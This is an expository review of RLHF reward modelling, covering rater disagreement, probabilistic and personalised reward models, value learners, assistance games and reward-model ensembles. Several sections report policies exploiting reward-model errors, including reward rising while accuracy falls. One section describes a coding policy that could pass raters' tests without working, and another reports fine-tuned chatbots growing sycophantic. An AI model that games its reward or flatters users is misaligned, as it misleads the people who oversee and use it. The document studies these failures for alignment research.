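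A model that draws each answer's utility from an independent distribution cannot match some patterns of rater preference, whatever the shape of the distributions. Suppose raters compare four answers to the question about sleep: two formatted plans and two single sentences. They all agree on which plan is better and which sentence is better, but half prefer either plan to either sentence, and the other half prefer either sentence to either plan. For the model to predict that the better plan always beats the worse one, every utility it might draw for the better plan must exceed every utility it might draw for the worse one. Some cut-off therefore separates the utilities of the two plans, and for the same reason another separates those of the two sentences. If the cut-off for plans is lower, the worse plan can never beat the better sentence. If it is higher, the worse sentence can never beat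 the better plan. Raters split 50–50 on both comparisons, so the model must get at least one of them wrong.

A Bradley–Terry model also fails, because it predicts a 75% win rate for the better plan both over the worse plan, where raters are unanimous, and over the worse sentence, where they are evenly split. Real data probably contains many such cases, since Zhang and colleagues found that length and formatting were among the most common causes of disagreement.

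Zhang and colleagues recognised the independence problem and added a correlation ρ between the two utilities. The variance of their difference becomes

s(a)² + s(b)² − 2ρ · s(a) · s(b)

In the example with a and b, the true correlation is 1, so the variance is 25 + 25 − 50 = 0 and the model correctly predicts that b always wins. But Zhang and colleagues estimate the correlation ρ from the share of raters who call a pair a tie. No rater would call a and b a tie, so their estimate of ρ would be 0 and the predicted chance that b wins would return to 56%.

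Their model still did better than DPL's normal version on real labels. On MultiPref, it matched raters' choices 66% of the time, compared with 53% for DPL and 65% for a Bradley–Terry model trained on the same individual labels. It also scored 0.62 at distinguishing pairs that strongly divided raters from pairs they agreed on, compared with 0.55 for DPL and 0.44 for Bradley–Terry; guessing would score 0.5. On HelpSteer2, their model and DPL differed by only 0.01 on this measure. Their loss also used ties and the strength of each preference, which DPL's loss does not, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the correlation.

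### What a fitted spread can mean

A wide spread of utilities for an answer suggests that comparisons involving it do not fit a single ranking. Siththaranjan and colleagues recommend that developers read such answers themselves. The spread does not show why the comparisons don't fit, because differences in taste, different instructions and careless mistakes can all produce the same win rates.

The size of the spread has no fixed meaning either. *Variance-aware Reward Modeling with Anchor Guidance* (Fang, Han and colleagues, 2026) proves that adding the same amount to every mean, or multiplying all the means and spreads by the same factor, doesn't change any predicted choice. Neither change affects r² or the order of the cautious scores. But when raters only compare answers to the same prompt, the means for each prompt can also shift by a different constant without changing the predicted choices.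 If r² is calculated across many prompts, these arbitrary constants add to the variance of the means and can make hidden context look less important than it is.

Comparisons may not determine which answer's utility varies between raters. Suppose half the raters prefer a plan to a sentence by 3 units of utility, and the other half prefer the sentence by 3. We can describe this by fixing the sentence's utility at 0 and making the plan's 3 or −3, or by fixing the plan's at 0 and making the sentence's 3 or −3. Both descriptions predict the same choices, but a cautious rule would reject the plan under the first and the sentence under the second. Comparisons with other answers can narrow the possibilities, but the result depends on the independence assumption.

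### Probabilistic reward models since 2023

Fang and colleagues set the scale of the version that uses normal distributions with extra labels, which record whether an answer's utility exceeds each of two thresholds. Suppose the thresholds are 0 for "acceptable" and 1 for "good". If 84% of judgements put an answer above the first and 50% put it above the second, the only normal distribution that fits has a mean of 1 and a standard deviation of 1. If the shares are 69% and 50%, the mean is still 1 but the standard deviation is 2.

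These labels came from another reward model or from DeepSeek-V4 judges, not from people. One judge's labels can place an answer on that judge's scale, but they are weak evidence of how widely people's utilities differ. Among models trained on MultiPref, Bradley–Terry was 72% accurate on the RewardBench benchmark, compared with 73% for the ordinary normal version and 78–82% with the extra labels. Some of this gain probably comes from the knowledge of the stronger models that supplied the labels. But on PPE-P, a benchmark of human preferences, the version with labels from DeepSeek-V4-Flash scored 58.2%, slightly below Bradley–Terry's 59.3%.

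Fang and colleagues also trained policies, which the 2023 experiment did not. The policy trained with the ordinary normal version soon learned to exploit that version's errors, while the policy trained with the extra-label version kept improving its answers or held their quality steady. A larger reward model scored the answers, so the test measures agreement with that model rather than with a varied group of people.

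*Learning Ordinal Probabilistic Reward from Preferences* (2026) presents a successor to the categorical version that fits a probability to each point on a rating scale and can also learn from labels of "good", "normal" and "bad". The paper proves that the Bradley–Terry model is the special case in which every answer's utility follows a Gumbel distribution of the same shape. Like DPL, the method draws the two answers' scores independently.

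The paper reports accuracy gains of 2.9% to 7.4% over earlier reward models. Its 32-billion-parameter model averaged 74.2% across four benchmarks, compared with 68.6% for a 27-billion-parameter Bradley–Terry model. But the Bradley–Terry model scored higher on PPE-P, 68.3% to 63.9%, and the two were trained from different language models. The benchmarks measure how often a reward model picks the right answer, so a high score is not evidence that the learned distributions match the disagreement among raters.

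### Inferring the type of rater

If a reward model knows something about the rater, it can apply one viewpoint to both answers. Poddar, Wan and colleagues (2024), in *Personalizing Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback with Variational Preference Learning*, train two networks together. An encoder turns a few of a rater's earlier choices into a list of numbers z, with a margin of uncertainty. The reward model receives z as well as the prompt and answer, and predicts the rater's next choice with a Bradley–Terry formula:

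P(a over b) = σ(r(a, z) − r(b, z))

Because both scores use the same z, this model can represent the crowd divided over plans and sentences, as long as z captures which style a rater likes. A penalty keeps the distribution of z close to a standard normal so that the encoder doesn't memorise each rater's choices. Developers need to know which comparisons came from the same person, but not who that person is.

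Poddar and colleagues tested the method on simulated raters. In the Pets dataset, two types of rater agree on the best and worst pets but disagree about the two in between. In a dataset derived from UltraFeedback, a collection of AI-scored answers, each rater cares about one quality, such as helpfulness or honesty. Kim and Kim later repeated the comparison with newer language models and a modified method in *Swap-guided Preference Learning for Personalized Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026). The table gives accuracy at predicting individual raters' choices, with the GPT-2 and Llama-2 results from the first paper and the Llama-3.1 results from the second.

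| Language model and raters | Bradley–Terry | DPL | Variational | Swap-guided |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2, pets, divided pairs only | 63% | 71% | 100% | – |
| GPT-2, two types | 50% | 50% | 75% | – |
| GPT-2, four types | 53% | 53% | 61% | – |
| Llama-2-7B, two types | 47% | 50% | 76% | – |
| Llama-3.1-8B, pets | 61% | 61% | 75% | 100% |
| Llama-3.1-8B, two types | 63% | 63% | 63% | 64% |
| Llama-3.1-8B, four types | 57% | 58% | 57% | 62% |

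The large early gains are partly due to the choice of test. Poddar and colleagues removed pairs on which all types of rater agreed, and when two equally common types always disagree, a model that doesn't account for who is rating can't exceed 50% accuracy. DPL was also at a disadvantage because it describes a population and isn't designed to predict what one person will choose.

Kim and Kim found that the variational method can stop using z. The reward model can predict many choices from the prompt and answers alone, and the penalty makes the training loss lower when the model ignores z. The encoder then gives the same output for every rater, so the method reduces to a single-score model. With four types of rater, this happened at every penalty strength they tried.

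To prevent the collapse, they invent an opposite for each rater, who makes every choice the other way round. Training pushes the encoder to give each pair opposite values of z, so z has to carry information about preferences. This prevented the collapse in all their tests, but the gain over Bradley–Terry was only about 1 percentage point with two types of rater and 5 with four.

Scores for different raters can also come out on different scales. Poddar and colleagues therefore replace an answer's score with its average probability of beating other answers for that rater, which always lies between 0 and 1. The result is a Borda count for one kind of rater. It works for a personalised policy, but a developer who averaged these scores over all raters would get the ordinary Borda count.

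#### Several reward models without rater identities

In *Pairwise Calibrated Rewards for Pluralistic Alignment*, Halpern, Procaccia and colleagues (2025) train a small set of reward models and give each a weight. Each model scores both answers from a single viewpoint, and training doesn't require knowing who made each choice. For every pair of answers, the total weight of the models that prefer one answer should match the share of raters who prefer it. Two equally weighted models, one favouring plans and one favouring sentences, would reproduce every win rate in the sleep example.

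A small set of reward models can be enough to approximate raters' win rates. If each of k models copies the preferences of one rater chosen at random, the expected squared error on a pair with win rate p is p(1 − p)/k, which is at most 1/(4k). With 25 models it is at most 0.01, or a typical error of at most 10 percentage points. Halpern and colleagues prove a bound that shrinks at the same rate. They also prove that finding a set that matches the win rates perfectly is computationally intractable in general, even for one prompt.

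The method needs labels from several raters for each pair, and even then, different sets of reward models can match the same labels. Suppose every comparison between three answers splits evenly. Half the raters may rank them A, B, C and the other half C, B, A, which makes B everyone's second choice. Or half may rank them A, C, B and the other half B, C, A, which makes C everyone's second choice. Both cases produce the same even splits, so we can't tell from anonymous comparisons which answer is the compromise. The weights also match only the order of answers, so they don't indicate how strongly anyone prefers one to another.

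### Tests with real people

The PRISM dataset allows a more realistic test of personalisation because it records who gave each rating. It contains ratings of chatbot answers by 1,500 people from 75 countries. *PEBS* (2026), a study of how to calibrate scores for individual raters, first trained one ordinary reward model on PRISM comparisons pooled across raters. This model correctly predicted 64% of the choices made by people whose data was not used in training.

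*EXACT* (2026) tested separate reward models, each trained on one person's comparisons. For ten people with about 20 comparisons each, average accuracy ranged from 50% to 59%, depending on the underlying language model. The two studies used different test sets, so their figures are only roughly comparable. Still, 20 comparisons seem too few to train a useful reward model for one person.

Sharing information between raters is one way round this problem. *One Adapts to Any* (2026) trains a common model that can adapt to a new person from a few examples. In its tests on summaries of Reddit posts, the model adapted to each new person using 50 of their comparisons. *P-GenRM* (2026) instead uses a generative reward model that writes a personalised evaluation before giving a score, which takes longer than computing a score directly.

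The most direct test of whether people notice the difference is a 2026 follow-up to PRISM. Kirk, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *PRISM-X*, brought back 530 participants two years after the original study. Each person talked to four chatbots without knowing which was which:

- an ordinary Llama model
- a Llama model that received a description of the user in its prompt
- a model fine-tuned with DPO on everyone's PRISM preferences
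- a model fine-tuned in a similar way that also learned a representation of each user

People preferred both fine-tuned models to the other two, but personalised fine-tuning was only marginally better than pooled fine-tuning. Pooled training may already provide some personalisation, because people who ask similar questions often like similar answers. Tastes may also have changed in two years. Both fine-tuned models became more sycophantic and more inclined to build a relationship with the user, which people rewarded in these short conversations.

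Kirk and colleagues also had GPT-4o imitate each participant. The simulated users ranked the four chatbots in roughly the same order as people did, but they predicted individual judgements much less well than people's own earlier answers would have. This is a reason for caution about the gains in the table above, which all came from simulated raters.

### What to do with a range of utilities

A developer who knew the whole distribution of utilities would still have to decide which answer to give. In the Pell Grant example, 80% of customers have high incomes. Mentioning the grant has a utility of −1 for each high-income customer and 10 for each low-income customer, while leaving it out has a utility of 0 for everyone.

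| Rule | Mention the grant | Leave it out | Preferred answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average utility | 1.2 | 0 | Mention |
| 1% quantile | −1 | 0 | Leave out |
| Utility of the worst-off group | −1 | 0 | Leave out |
| Largest loss compared with a group's favourite | 1 | 10 | Mention |
| Separate models | 10 for low-income users | 0 for high-income users | Depends on the user |

Average utility lets a strong minority preference outweigh a weak majority one, which is why it favors including the grant. But anonymous choices generally don't reveal this average. DPL has the same limit because it fits the same distributions to any two populations that make the same choices. Even with richer feedback, the average could hide serious harm to a few people.

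Scoring answers by a cautious quantile helps guard against answers to which some raters have a serious objection that the developer did not anticipate. The developer does not have to list groups or objectives, and in the 2023 experiment this method reduced the preference for harmful answers. Fang and colleagues also found that choosing the best of several answers by a lower quantile gave better results, according to their larger reward model.

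However, the quantile treats all disagreement as a sign of danger. It leaves out the Pell Grant because most customers mildly dislike reading about it, no matter how much it helps the rest. It also depends on the least reliable part of the fitted distribution. In the example with A, B and C, the lowest true utilities are 0, 1 and 2, so a cautious rule should choose C, but the normal distributions that match the win rates would make it choose B.

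Looking after the worst-off group seems a better way to protect a minority, and a 2024 method called MaxMin-RLHF takes its name from this idea. But the table shows that the group it protects depends on the starting point. If leaving out the grant counts as zero for everyone, high-income customers are worst off when the chatbot mentions it, so the rule protects them from a minor annoyance. If the developer instead measures each group's loss compared with its favourite answer, the rule protects low-income customers. A small group with extreme preferences could also control the outcome, and the developer has to know the groups, which anonymous comparisons may not reveal.

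Separate models avoid a compromise and, in this example, raise average utility from 1.2 to 2. They are less attractive when people have given little data, and the results from *PRISM-X* suggest that the benefit over a good shared model can be small. Halpern and colleagues warn that extreme personalisation can create echo chambers and reinforce people's biases. They prefer a limited set of models. A system could use the set to show several answers, let users choose a viewpoint, or pick a model at random according to its weight.

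Personalisation also works poorly when an answer affects people other than the user. A model fitted to someone who wants harmful help would learn to give it, which the cautious quantile was meant to prevent. Developers could let users choose length and tone while applying one cautious rule to safety, but they would have to decide which disagreements are matters of taste.

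## Does a system trained this way pursue the hidden human objective?

RLHF can miss the hidden human objective at two points. The reward model may estimate what people want incorrectly, and the trained policy may not pursue what the reward model measures.

In standard RLHF, the latent objective appears only when the reward model is fitted. The formula that policy training maximises contains no hidden quantity, no probability that the scores are wrong and no reference to raters. If every rater's preferences changed after the fit, policy training would stay the same.

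### Value learners

Dewey (2011), in *Learning What to Value*, proposed a different kind of agent. He argued that a reinforcement learner has the goal of maximising reward, which is generally not the human goal that the reward was meant to promote. A value learner starts with a set of possible utility functions and a rule for what counts as evidence about them. It picks the action with the highest

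Σ P(U | evidence) · U(outcome)

averaged over the outcomes the action might have. The sum covers every utility function U in the set. The evidence includes whatever the agent will have observed by the end, so the agent takes into account what it may still learn. To a value learner, a rater's choice is a clue about U, and a high score has no worth of its own.

*Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) turns a similar idea into a game for two players, a human and a robot. Both receive the same reward, which depends on a parameter θ that only the human observes. The robot's fixed objective is to maximise the human's reward, whatever the value of θ. If it learns that someone wants coffee, it should therefore fetch coffee for that person, not want coffee itself. The paper proves that, under the best pair of strategies, the robot needs to keep track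 of only the current state of the world and its probabilities for θ.

One version of the game resembles RLHF. It has a learning phase, in which the human acts and the robot gathers evidence about the reward, and a deployment phase, in which the robot acts alone. The robot gets no more evidence during deployment, so its best policy then is to maximise the average of the possible rewards, weighted by their probabilities.

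### When asking is worth the cost

Suppose a system has two hypotheses about what its user wants, with probabilities 0.6 and 0.4. It can take action A, take action B, do nothing, or ask the user, at a loss of 0.1, and then take the better action.

| Choice | Payoff under hypothesis 1 | Payoff under hypothesis 2 | Expected payoff |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1 | −2 | −0.2 |
| B | −2 | 1 | −0.8 |
| Do nothing | 0 | 0 | 0 |
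| Ask, then act | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.9 |

A system that optimises the most likely hypothesis takes action A and expects a payoff of 1, although the true expected payoff is −0.2. A system that optimises the averaged reward does nothing. A value learner asks the human and expects a payoff of 0.9.

If asking were impossible, the value learner would also do nothing, so it would behave exactly like the system with the averaged reward. This remains true with a penalty for drift, because the training objective is linear in the score, so averaging it over hypotheses gives the average score minus the same penalty. Standard RLHF differs slightly because it keeps only the best-fitting scores instead of averaging over hypotheses, but the difference is small for answers that raters have compared many times.

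The benefit of asking depends on how reliable the user's reply is and whether the system accounts for that reliability. If replies are right 70% of the time, asking has an expected value of 0.08 for a system that accounts for this. If they are right less than about 64% of the time, such a system should do nothing. But a system that treats every reply as correct when only 60% are loses 0.3 on average, which is worse than taking action A without asking.

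A policy trained with RLHF can learn to ask questions too, if raters reward them. *AssistanceZero* (Laidlaw, Bronstein and colleagues, 2025) argues that the usual set-up discourages asking them, because raters compare single replies and don't see the better answer a question would have led to.

The ability to ask clarifying questions can also be added after training. *Rational Clarification by Assistive Agents via Value-of-Information Reasoning* (Nguyen-Hien, Teh and colleagues, 2026) presents an assistant that keeps several guesses about the user's intent, written in ordinary language and weighted by how well they fit the conversation. For each candidate question, it simulates the user's replies, updates the weights and estimates how much the replies would improve its next action. It asks only when the expected improvement outweighs the burden of asking.

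On a household planning task, the assistant satisfied 56–59% of users' preferences. A model fine-tuned to ask clarifying questions satisfied 44% and asked about five times as many questions. When users could easily correct a mistake afterwards, the assistant often acted before asking. Ordinary reasoning models did not adapt like this, and generally asked fewer questions as their reasoning effort increased. Language models played the users in these tests, so the results don't establish how well the method interprets real people.

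### A value learner with the wrong rater model

Dewey's definition leaves open how human behaviour counts as evidence. Suppose a value learner assumes that all comparisons come from one Bradley–Terry rater. Bayes' rule gives its probability for a set of scores r:

P(r | data) ∝ P(r) · Π σ(r(x, y⁺) − r(x, y⁻)) = P(r) · exp(−L(r))

Here L is the same loss that RLHF minimises. Write ℓ(r) for the expected loss on a single comparison. After n comparisons L(r) is close to n · ℓ(r), so for any two sets of scores

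odds of r over r′ ≈ prior odds × exp(n · (ℓ(r′) − ℓ(r)))

With enough pooled comparisons, even a small difference in expected loss outweighs the prior odds, so the value learner puts almost all its probability on the scores that minimise that loss. A reward model learns the same scores, which rank answers by Borda count, by the Borda theorem.

In the earlier example with A, B and C, the best-fitting scores put B first, although A has the highest expected utility. Scores that rank A at least as high as B raise the expected loss by at least 0.0012 per comparison. If the data match the true win rates and the prior odds are even, the odds favor the best-fitting scores over the best of these alternatives by 3.4 to 1 after 1,000 comparisons and by nearly 190,000 to 1 after 10,000. By then the value learner also has no reason to ask anyone whether A is better, because it already assigns a probability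 of nearly 1 to B being better.

This is a case of a general result about Bayesian inference with a misspecified model. The expected loss equals the KL divergence from the raters' true choice probabilities to the predicted ones, plus a constant. Kleijn and van der Vaart (2006), in *Misspecification in infinite-dimensional Bayesian statistics*, prove that, for independent observations from one source, the posterior concentrates on the members of the model with the smallest KL divergence from the truth. The prior must give enough weight to the region around those members, and the model must not be too complex for the amount of data. Ramamoorthi, Sriram and Martin (2013), in *On Posterior Concentration in Misspecified Models*, use examples to show that the usual condition on the prior is not sufficient alone.

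For a short list of answers with bounded scores, these conditions are easy to meet. They are harder to check for a neural network. Comparisons may also provide little information about answers unlike any that raters have seen, and choices by the same rater are not independent.

A wrong model can still lead to a correct conclusion. Kleijn and van der Vaart show that Bayesian regression that assumes normally distributed errors can still recover the true curve when the errors have another distribution. Similarly, some kinds of hidden context, such as independent errors that affect every answer in the same way, leave the RLHF ranking correct.

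A value learner can do better if its hypotheses include raters who differ from one another. Consider the two populations whose comparisons between answers A and B always split evenly, although B's expected utility is 1 in one population and −1 in the other, with A at 0. A value learner that starts with even odds between these populations will still have even odds after a billion comparisons. It expects B to be worth 0, as does a value learner that assumes one Bradley–Terry rater. But the first learner would give up as much as 0.5 in utility for ratings that show which population it has, while the second would give up nothing because it is certain that the answers are equally good.

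The advantage comes from having the right hypotheses, and referring to a latent objective doesn't correct a wrong rater model. The same applies when raters are misled. If a value learner's hypotheses don't include the possibility that a confident tone sways raters, it will count the tone's effect as part of what they want.

### Measuring uncertainty with several reward models

*A Unifying Lens on Reward Uncertainty in RLHF* (Hahami, Zimmermann and colleagues, 2026) points out that an ordinary Bradley–Terry reward model doesn't measure its own uncertainty. Developers often address this with an ensemble: they train several reward models from different random starting points and see where their scores differ. The spread in these scores reflects how poorly the data determines an answer's score, whereas the spread in DPL is meant to describe hidden context.

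Developers can then average the scores, take the lowest one, or subtract a penalty that grows with the variance. Hahami and colleagues derive all three from one formula:

cautious score = −β · log(average of exp(−r / β))

The average runs over the reward models in the ensemble. When β is very large, the formula gives the mean score, and as β approaches zero it gives the lowest score. If the scores follow a normal distribution, it gives the mean minus σ²/(2β), where σ² is the variance of the scores.

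Suppose eight of ten reward models give an answer a score of 2 and the other two give it −1:

| Rule | β = 1 | β = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|
| Mean | 1.4 | 1.4 |
| Lowest score | −1 | −1 |
| Cautious score, exact | 0.43 | −0.84 |
| Mean minus variance / 2β | 0.6 | −6.6 |

With β = 0.1, the variance rule gives a score far below that of any reward model in the ensemble, because the scores form two clusters rather than a normal distribution.

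A value learner that can't learn any more would use the mean. Lowering the score out of caution is a separate choice, which makes sense if a developer expects training to steer the policy toward answers with mistakenly high scores. Hahami and colleagues also derive an optimistic rule by treating exp(r / β) as the probability that an answer is optimal. This rule raises the score of an uncertain answer and would give 1.79 here with β = 1, so uncertainty alone doesn't determine whether the score should go up or down.

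#### Errors that every reward model shares

*Helping or Herding?* (Eisenstein et al., 2023) found that policies exploited ensembles of reward models less than single reward models. Ensembles whose members were pretrained separately worked better than those whose members differed only in fine-tuning. Some exploits still worked against both kinds of ensemble because all the reward models made similar errors.

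The benefit of adding reward models shrinks quickly when their errors are correlated. Afrin and Shihab (2026), in *Evaluator Ensembles Under Reward Hacking*, measure the size of an ensemble by the number of independent reward models that would be equally accurate on average. For J reward models with an average error correlation of ρ, this is

J / (1 + (J − 1) · ρ)

With a correlation of 0.5, ten reward models are worth 1.8 independent ones, and a thousand are still worth slightly less than two.

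Afrin and Shihab also prove that nobody can detect a shared error from the scores alone. If an answer's true quality rises by any amount h and every reward model's error falls by h, all the scores stay the same. The models in an ensemble can therefore agree perfectly on an answer that they all greatly overrate. Detecting this requires outside evidence of quality, such as a program that checks the answer.

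In *Reinforcement Learning from Meta-Evaluation* (2026), several language models judged another model's solutions to school mathematics problems, and their combined judgement served as its reward. Accuracy improved at first, but later in training it fell while the reward kept rising, as had also happened with a single judge.

Disagreement between raters can produce a shared error of this kind. In the example with A, B and C, every reward model trained on enough of the same comparisons will put B first, and their agreement will make that ranking look reliable. An ensemble measures the uncertainty that more comparisons would remove, but this error remains however many comparisons the developers collect.

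### Collecting feedback again

Developers can also collect new ratings after training a policy, so that the reward model has data on the answers the policy now produces. Wolf, Kirk and Musolesi (2025), in *Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF*, ran four rounds of this process with a small language model. They used a larger reward model in place of human raters so they could compare the learned scores with the larger model's scores.

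The policies exploited the reward model less with each round, though most methods gained little after the third and a small amount of exploitation remained after the fourth. Pooling the comparisons from all rounds worked much better than the alternatives. Starting each round from the original language model was reliable, while policies carried over from one round to the next often failed to recover from early exploitation.

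Because one scorer judged everything, the experiment tests whether new rounds correct estimation errors, but not whether they resolve disagreements between people. Each round also changes which answers are compared, and when real raters disagree, this can change the ranking even with unlimited data.

Asghari, Chute and colleagues (2026), in *Efficient Exploration at Scale*, go further by updating the reward model and the policy after every batch of 64 prompts. Their method uses an ensemble to estimate uncertainty and selects pairs of answers whose comparison should be informative. It needed fewer than 20,000 choices to match ordinary RLHF with 200,000. They extrapolate that one million choices would match ordinary RLHF with a billion, but have not tested this.

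Selecting informative comparisons brings RLHF closer to value learning, because the system looks for evidence about the objective. But the simulated raters in this experiment followed the Bradley–Terry model exactly, so the result shows how much faster a system can learn when its rater model is right. The same method might reach the wrong scores sooner if the rater model is wrong.

### Assistance games in practice

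Cooperative inverse reinforcement learning is now better known as an assistance game. Researchers had solved such games only in toy settings with a handful of possible goals. Laidlaw and colleagues built a much larger one in a Minecraft-like world, where a human and an assistant build a house together on a grid of 11 × 10 × 10 blocks. Only the human sees the plan, which could be any of more than 10⁴⁰⁰ possible houses. Both players gain one point for each block correctly placed or removed and lose one for each mistake.

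With the best version of a standard reinforcement learning algorithm, the assistant built only 7% of the house. It had to learn how to guess the plan while also learning how to act on its guess, and the reward was very noisy. Early in training, the clearest lesson was that placing blocks usually loses points.

AssistanceZero separates the two tasks. It trains a network with four outputs: the next action, the value of the current position, a probability for each type of block at each location in the plan, and a prediction of the human's next action. A search procedure uses these outputs to try out sequences of actions before choosing one. With the same simulated human, this assistant built 27% of the house and reduced the human's actions from 200 to 158.

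The researchers then compared it with two imitation methods, using a more realistic simulated human. The first, pretraining, trains a model to predict what the human will do next. The second fine-tunes that model on recordings of an expert human assistant.

| Assistant | House completed | Actions by the human | Share built by the assistant |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 90.0% | 245 | – |
| Pretraining | 89.8% | 240 | 2.3% |
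| Fine-tuning on an expert | 90.4% | 241 | 2.9% |
| AssistanceZero | 92.6% | 179 | 26.0% |

Real participants rated AssistanceZero's helpfulness at 3.1 out of 5, compared with 1.7 for the fine-tuned assistant and 4.0 for a human expert. They were impressed by how it learned from corrections. For example, after someone removed a block from a wall that was too high, it removed the other extra blocks.

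These results show that a system can act usefully while uncertain about a very large set of goals. They don't show that assistance games beat RLHF, because Laidlaw and colleagues did not train an RLHF assistant. The researchers thought a rater would find it hard to judge one action, such as a step to the left, in isolation.

Because the researchers drew each plan from a dataset of houses, they could also compute the true reward exactly, which chatbot developers cannot do. For language models, they suggest drawing tasks from a large set of written descriptions, having one language model play the user, and having another judge whether the conversation completed the task. The judge would see the task description, so the assistant would gain less by fooling the user. But the judge's verdict would then be the reward, so the reward would reflect what people want only as well as the descriptions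 and the judge do.

#### Theoretical limits

*Provably Optimal Learning Algorithms for Assistance Games* (Ananthakrishnan, Bedaywi and colleagues, 2026) studies a human and an assistant who play many rounds and must learn to understand each other. In each round, the human sees the current goal and acts. The assistant sees only that action and responds, and both receive the same reward.

With the first efficient algorithms that have a proven guarantee, the pair's average reward over time approaches at least 1 − 1/e, or about 63%, of what the best fixed pair of strategies would have earned. If a widely held conjecture in complexity theory is true, no efficient algorithm can guarantee a higher fraction in every game, though some games may be much easier.

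The guarantee relies on the assistant seeing the true reward after each round. A chatbot sees at most whether the user seems satisfied, and a user who mistakes a wrong answer for a right one will seem satisfied with it.

### Misjudging how people communicate

An assistance game also changes what the human should do. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues give an example in which a person makes two items, each a paperclip or a staple, and a robot then makes either 90 of one kind or 50 of each. Suppose a paperclip is worth 0.52 to the person and a staple 0.48. Someone working alone would make two paperclips. A robot that expects the person to act this way would then make 90 more, for a total value of 47.8. If the person instead makes one of each to signal that the two are almost equally valuable, and the robot understands the signal, it makes 50 of each, for a total value of 51.

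A rater who thinks a chatbot is generally too wordy might choose the shorter of two answers to make that point, even if the longer one is slightly better. The Bradley–Terry model would treat that choice as a judgment of which answer is better.

Milli and Dragan (2019), in *Literal or Pedagogic Human?*, ask what happens when a robot misjudges which kind of person it is dealing with. A literal person simply acts well, while a pedagogic person acts so as to teach. A literal robot expects the former and a pedagogic robot the latter. They prove that the shared payoffs always follow this order, from best to worst, with ties possible:

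1. pedagogic robot, pedagogic person
2. literal robot, pedagogic person
3. literal robot, literal person
4. pedagogic robot, literal person

Each robot is the best response to the person it expects, which proves that the first pair in the ranking does at least as well as the second, and the third at least as well as the fourth. The pedagogic person does at least as well with the literal robot as the literal person does, so the second pair does at least as well as the third. A robot that reads lessons into ordinary behaviour therefore does no better than one that misses lessons someone intended.

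A test of this used data from 60 people, who moved through a grid where some tile colours cost points. In the literal condition, participants earned points only for their own moves. In the pedagogic condition, they knew that a learner would see their route and that they would also earn the learner's points. As predicted, the pedagogic robot with literal people did worse than the literal robot with people who were trying to teach. Even when people were trying to teach, the literal robot inferred the costs at least as well as the pedagogic one, though the difference was not significant.

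The pedagogic model was the better fit for only 70% of the people asked to teach. Simulating this mixture of teachers reduced the pedagogic robot's accuracy to 90% and hardly affected the literal robot, but it explained only part of the gap.

Milli and Dragan prove that one model of people can predict their behaviour better than another and still be worse at inferring their objective. In their example with nine observations, one model gives the observed behaviour four times the probability that the other does. But when the models are used to infer the objectives from that behaviour, the better predictor gives the true objectives a joint probability of 12.5%, while the other gives them 14.8%. This matters for RLHF because developers often judge reward models by how well they predict raters' choices on new pairs, which tests only prediction.

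Lazarski and Fernández Fisac (2026), in *Corrigible Assistance in One Round*, defend the pedagogic assumption on other grounds. In their example, a person and a robot are building one of two shapes out of blocks. For the first shape, the next block can go on top or at the side, and for the second it must go at the side. The person wants the second shape, but the robot starts by giving it a probability of only 20%. If the person puts a block at the side, a literal robot raises that probability only to 33%, because someone building the first shape would have done the same half the time. The robot then completes the first shape, and no move by the person can prevent this.

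A pedagogic robot infers that the person wants the second shape, because someone who wanted the first would have put the block on top to avoid confusion. Lazarski and Fernández Fisac argue that this reasoning makes the robot easier to steer even if its model of people is inaccurate. Their proof covers a special class of games in which each goal has its own distinctive action, so a single action can reveal the goal. A choice between two chatbot answers seems unlikely to reveal everything a rater wants.

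### Estimate or proxy?

On one reading of RLHF, the reward model is an adequate estimate of the latent objective as long as developers refit it often. Any practical system has to act on stored estimates, and even an ideal robot in the deployment phase of an assistance game maximises a fixed function. Developers can supply the parts of value learning that the policy lacks by noticing when answers go wrong, collecting new comparisons and training again. On this view, the value learner is the whole process, including the people who run it. The results of Wolf and colleagues support this view to the extent that later rounds reduced exploitation.

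On the opposite reading, the reward model is a proxy for the human objective, and human judgments no longer correct it once developers freeze it. Policy training searches for answers with high scores, including those scored high by mistake. The scores can therefore be accurate for typical answers but inaccurate for the ones the policy ends up giving. Nothing in the policy's objective makes it avoid or report such answers.

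The two readings mostly describe different parts of the process. The reward model is a frozen proxy during policy training, but developers can refit it to new evidence between rounds. How often they refit it matters less than whether the new evidence could expose the error. New comparisons can correct a score that was wrong because raters had never seen that kind of answer, but they can't correct a bias that raters still have or recover strengths of preference that anonymous choices don't reveal. For those errors, frequent refitting keeps the reward model close to raters' choices without bringing it closer to what they want.

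### What the policy aims at

Even a perfect reward model would not determine what the policy aims at. The policy doesn't normally receive the score as an input. The training algorithm uses the score to adjust the policy's parameters, and the reward model is usually not used after training.

A coding assistant rewarded for programs that raters approve might learn to write programs that work, programs that look as if they work, or programs that pass the tests a rater is likely to run. If these are the same programs on every training prompt, all three tendencies earn the same score, so training does not favor any of them. They produce different results only when a program has a fault that raters would miss.

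A policy can learn a better aim than its reward specifies. For example, it might learn to write working programs even though the reward model slightly favours long ones, if that bias seldom affected the comparison between answers during training. The quality of the reward therefore doesn't establish whether the policy's aim is good.

Describing the policy as maximising anything may also be misleading. The best policy under the RLHF objective is a reweighted version of the starting model, so it keeps many habits that the reward model neither favours nor penalises. Actual training doesn't reach that optimum either. The policies that Wolf and colleagues carried from round to round often kept the effects of earlier exploitation after the reward model had improved, so their behaviour depended on training history as well as current scores. This evidence comes from a small model and concerns only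 behaviour, from which aims have to be inferred.

Assistance games don't remove this gap. AssistanceZero's network produces explicit guesses about the plan, which researchers can inspect. But when Laidlaw and colleagues turned off the search that uses those guesses and let the network choose actions directly, the assistant built the same share of the house. It was then a trained policy that turned observations into actions, as a chatbot does, and researchers could tell whether it was still working towards the human's goal only by observing its behaviour in new situations.
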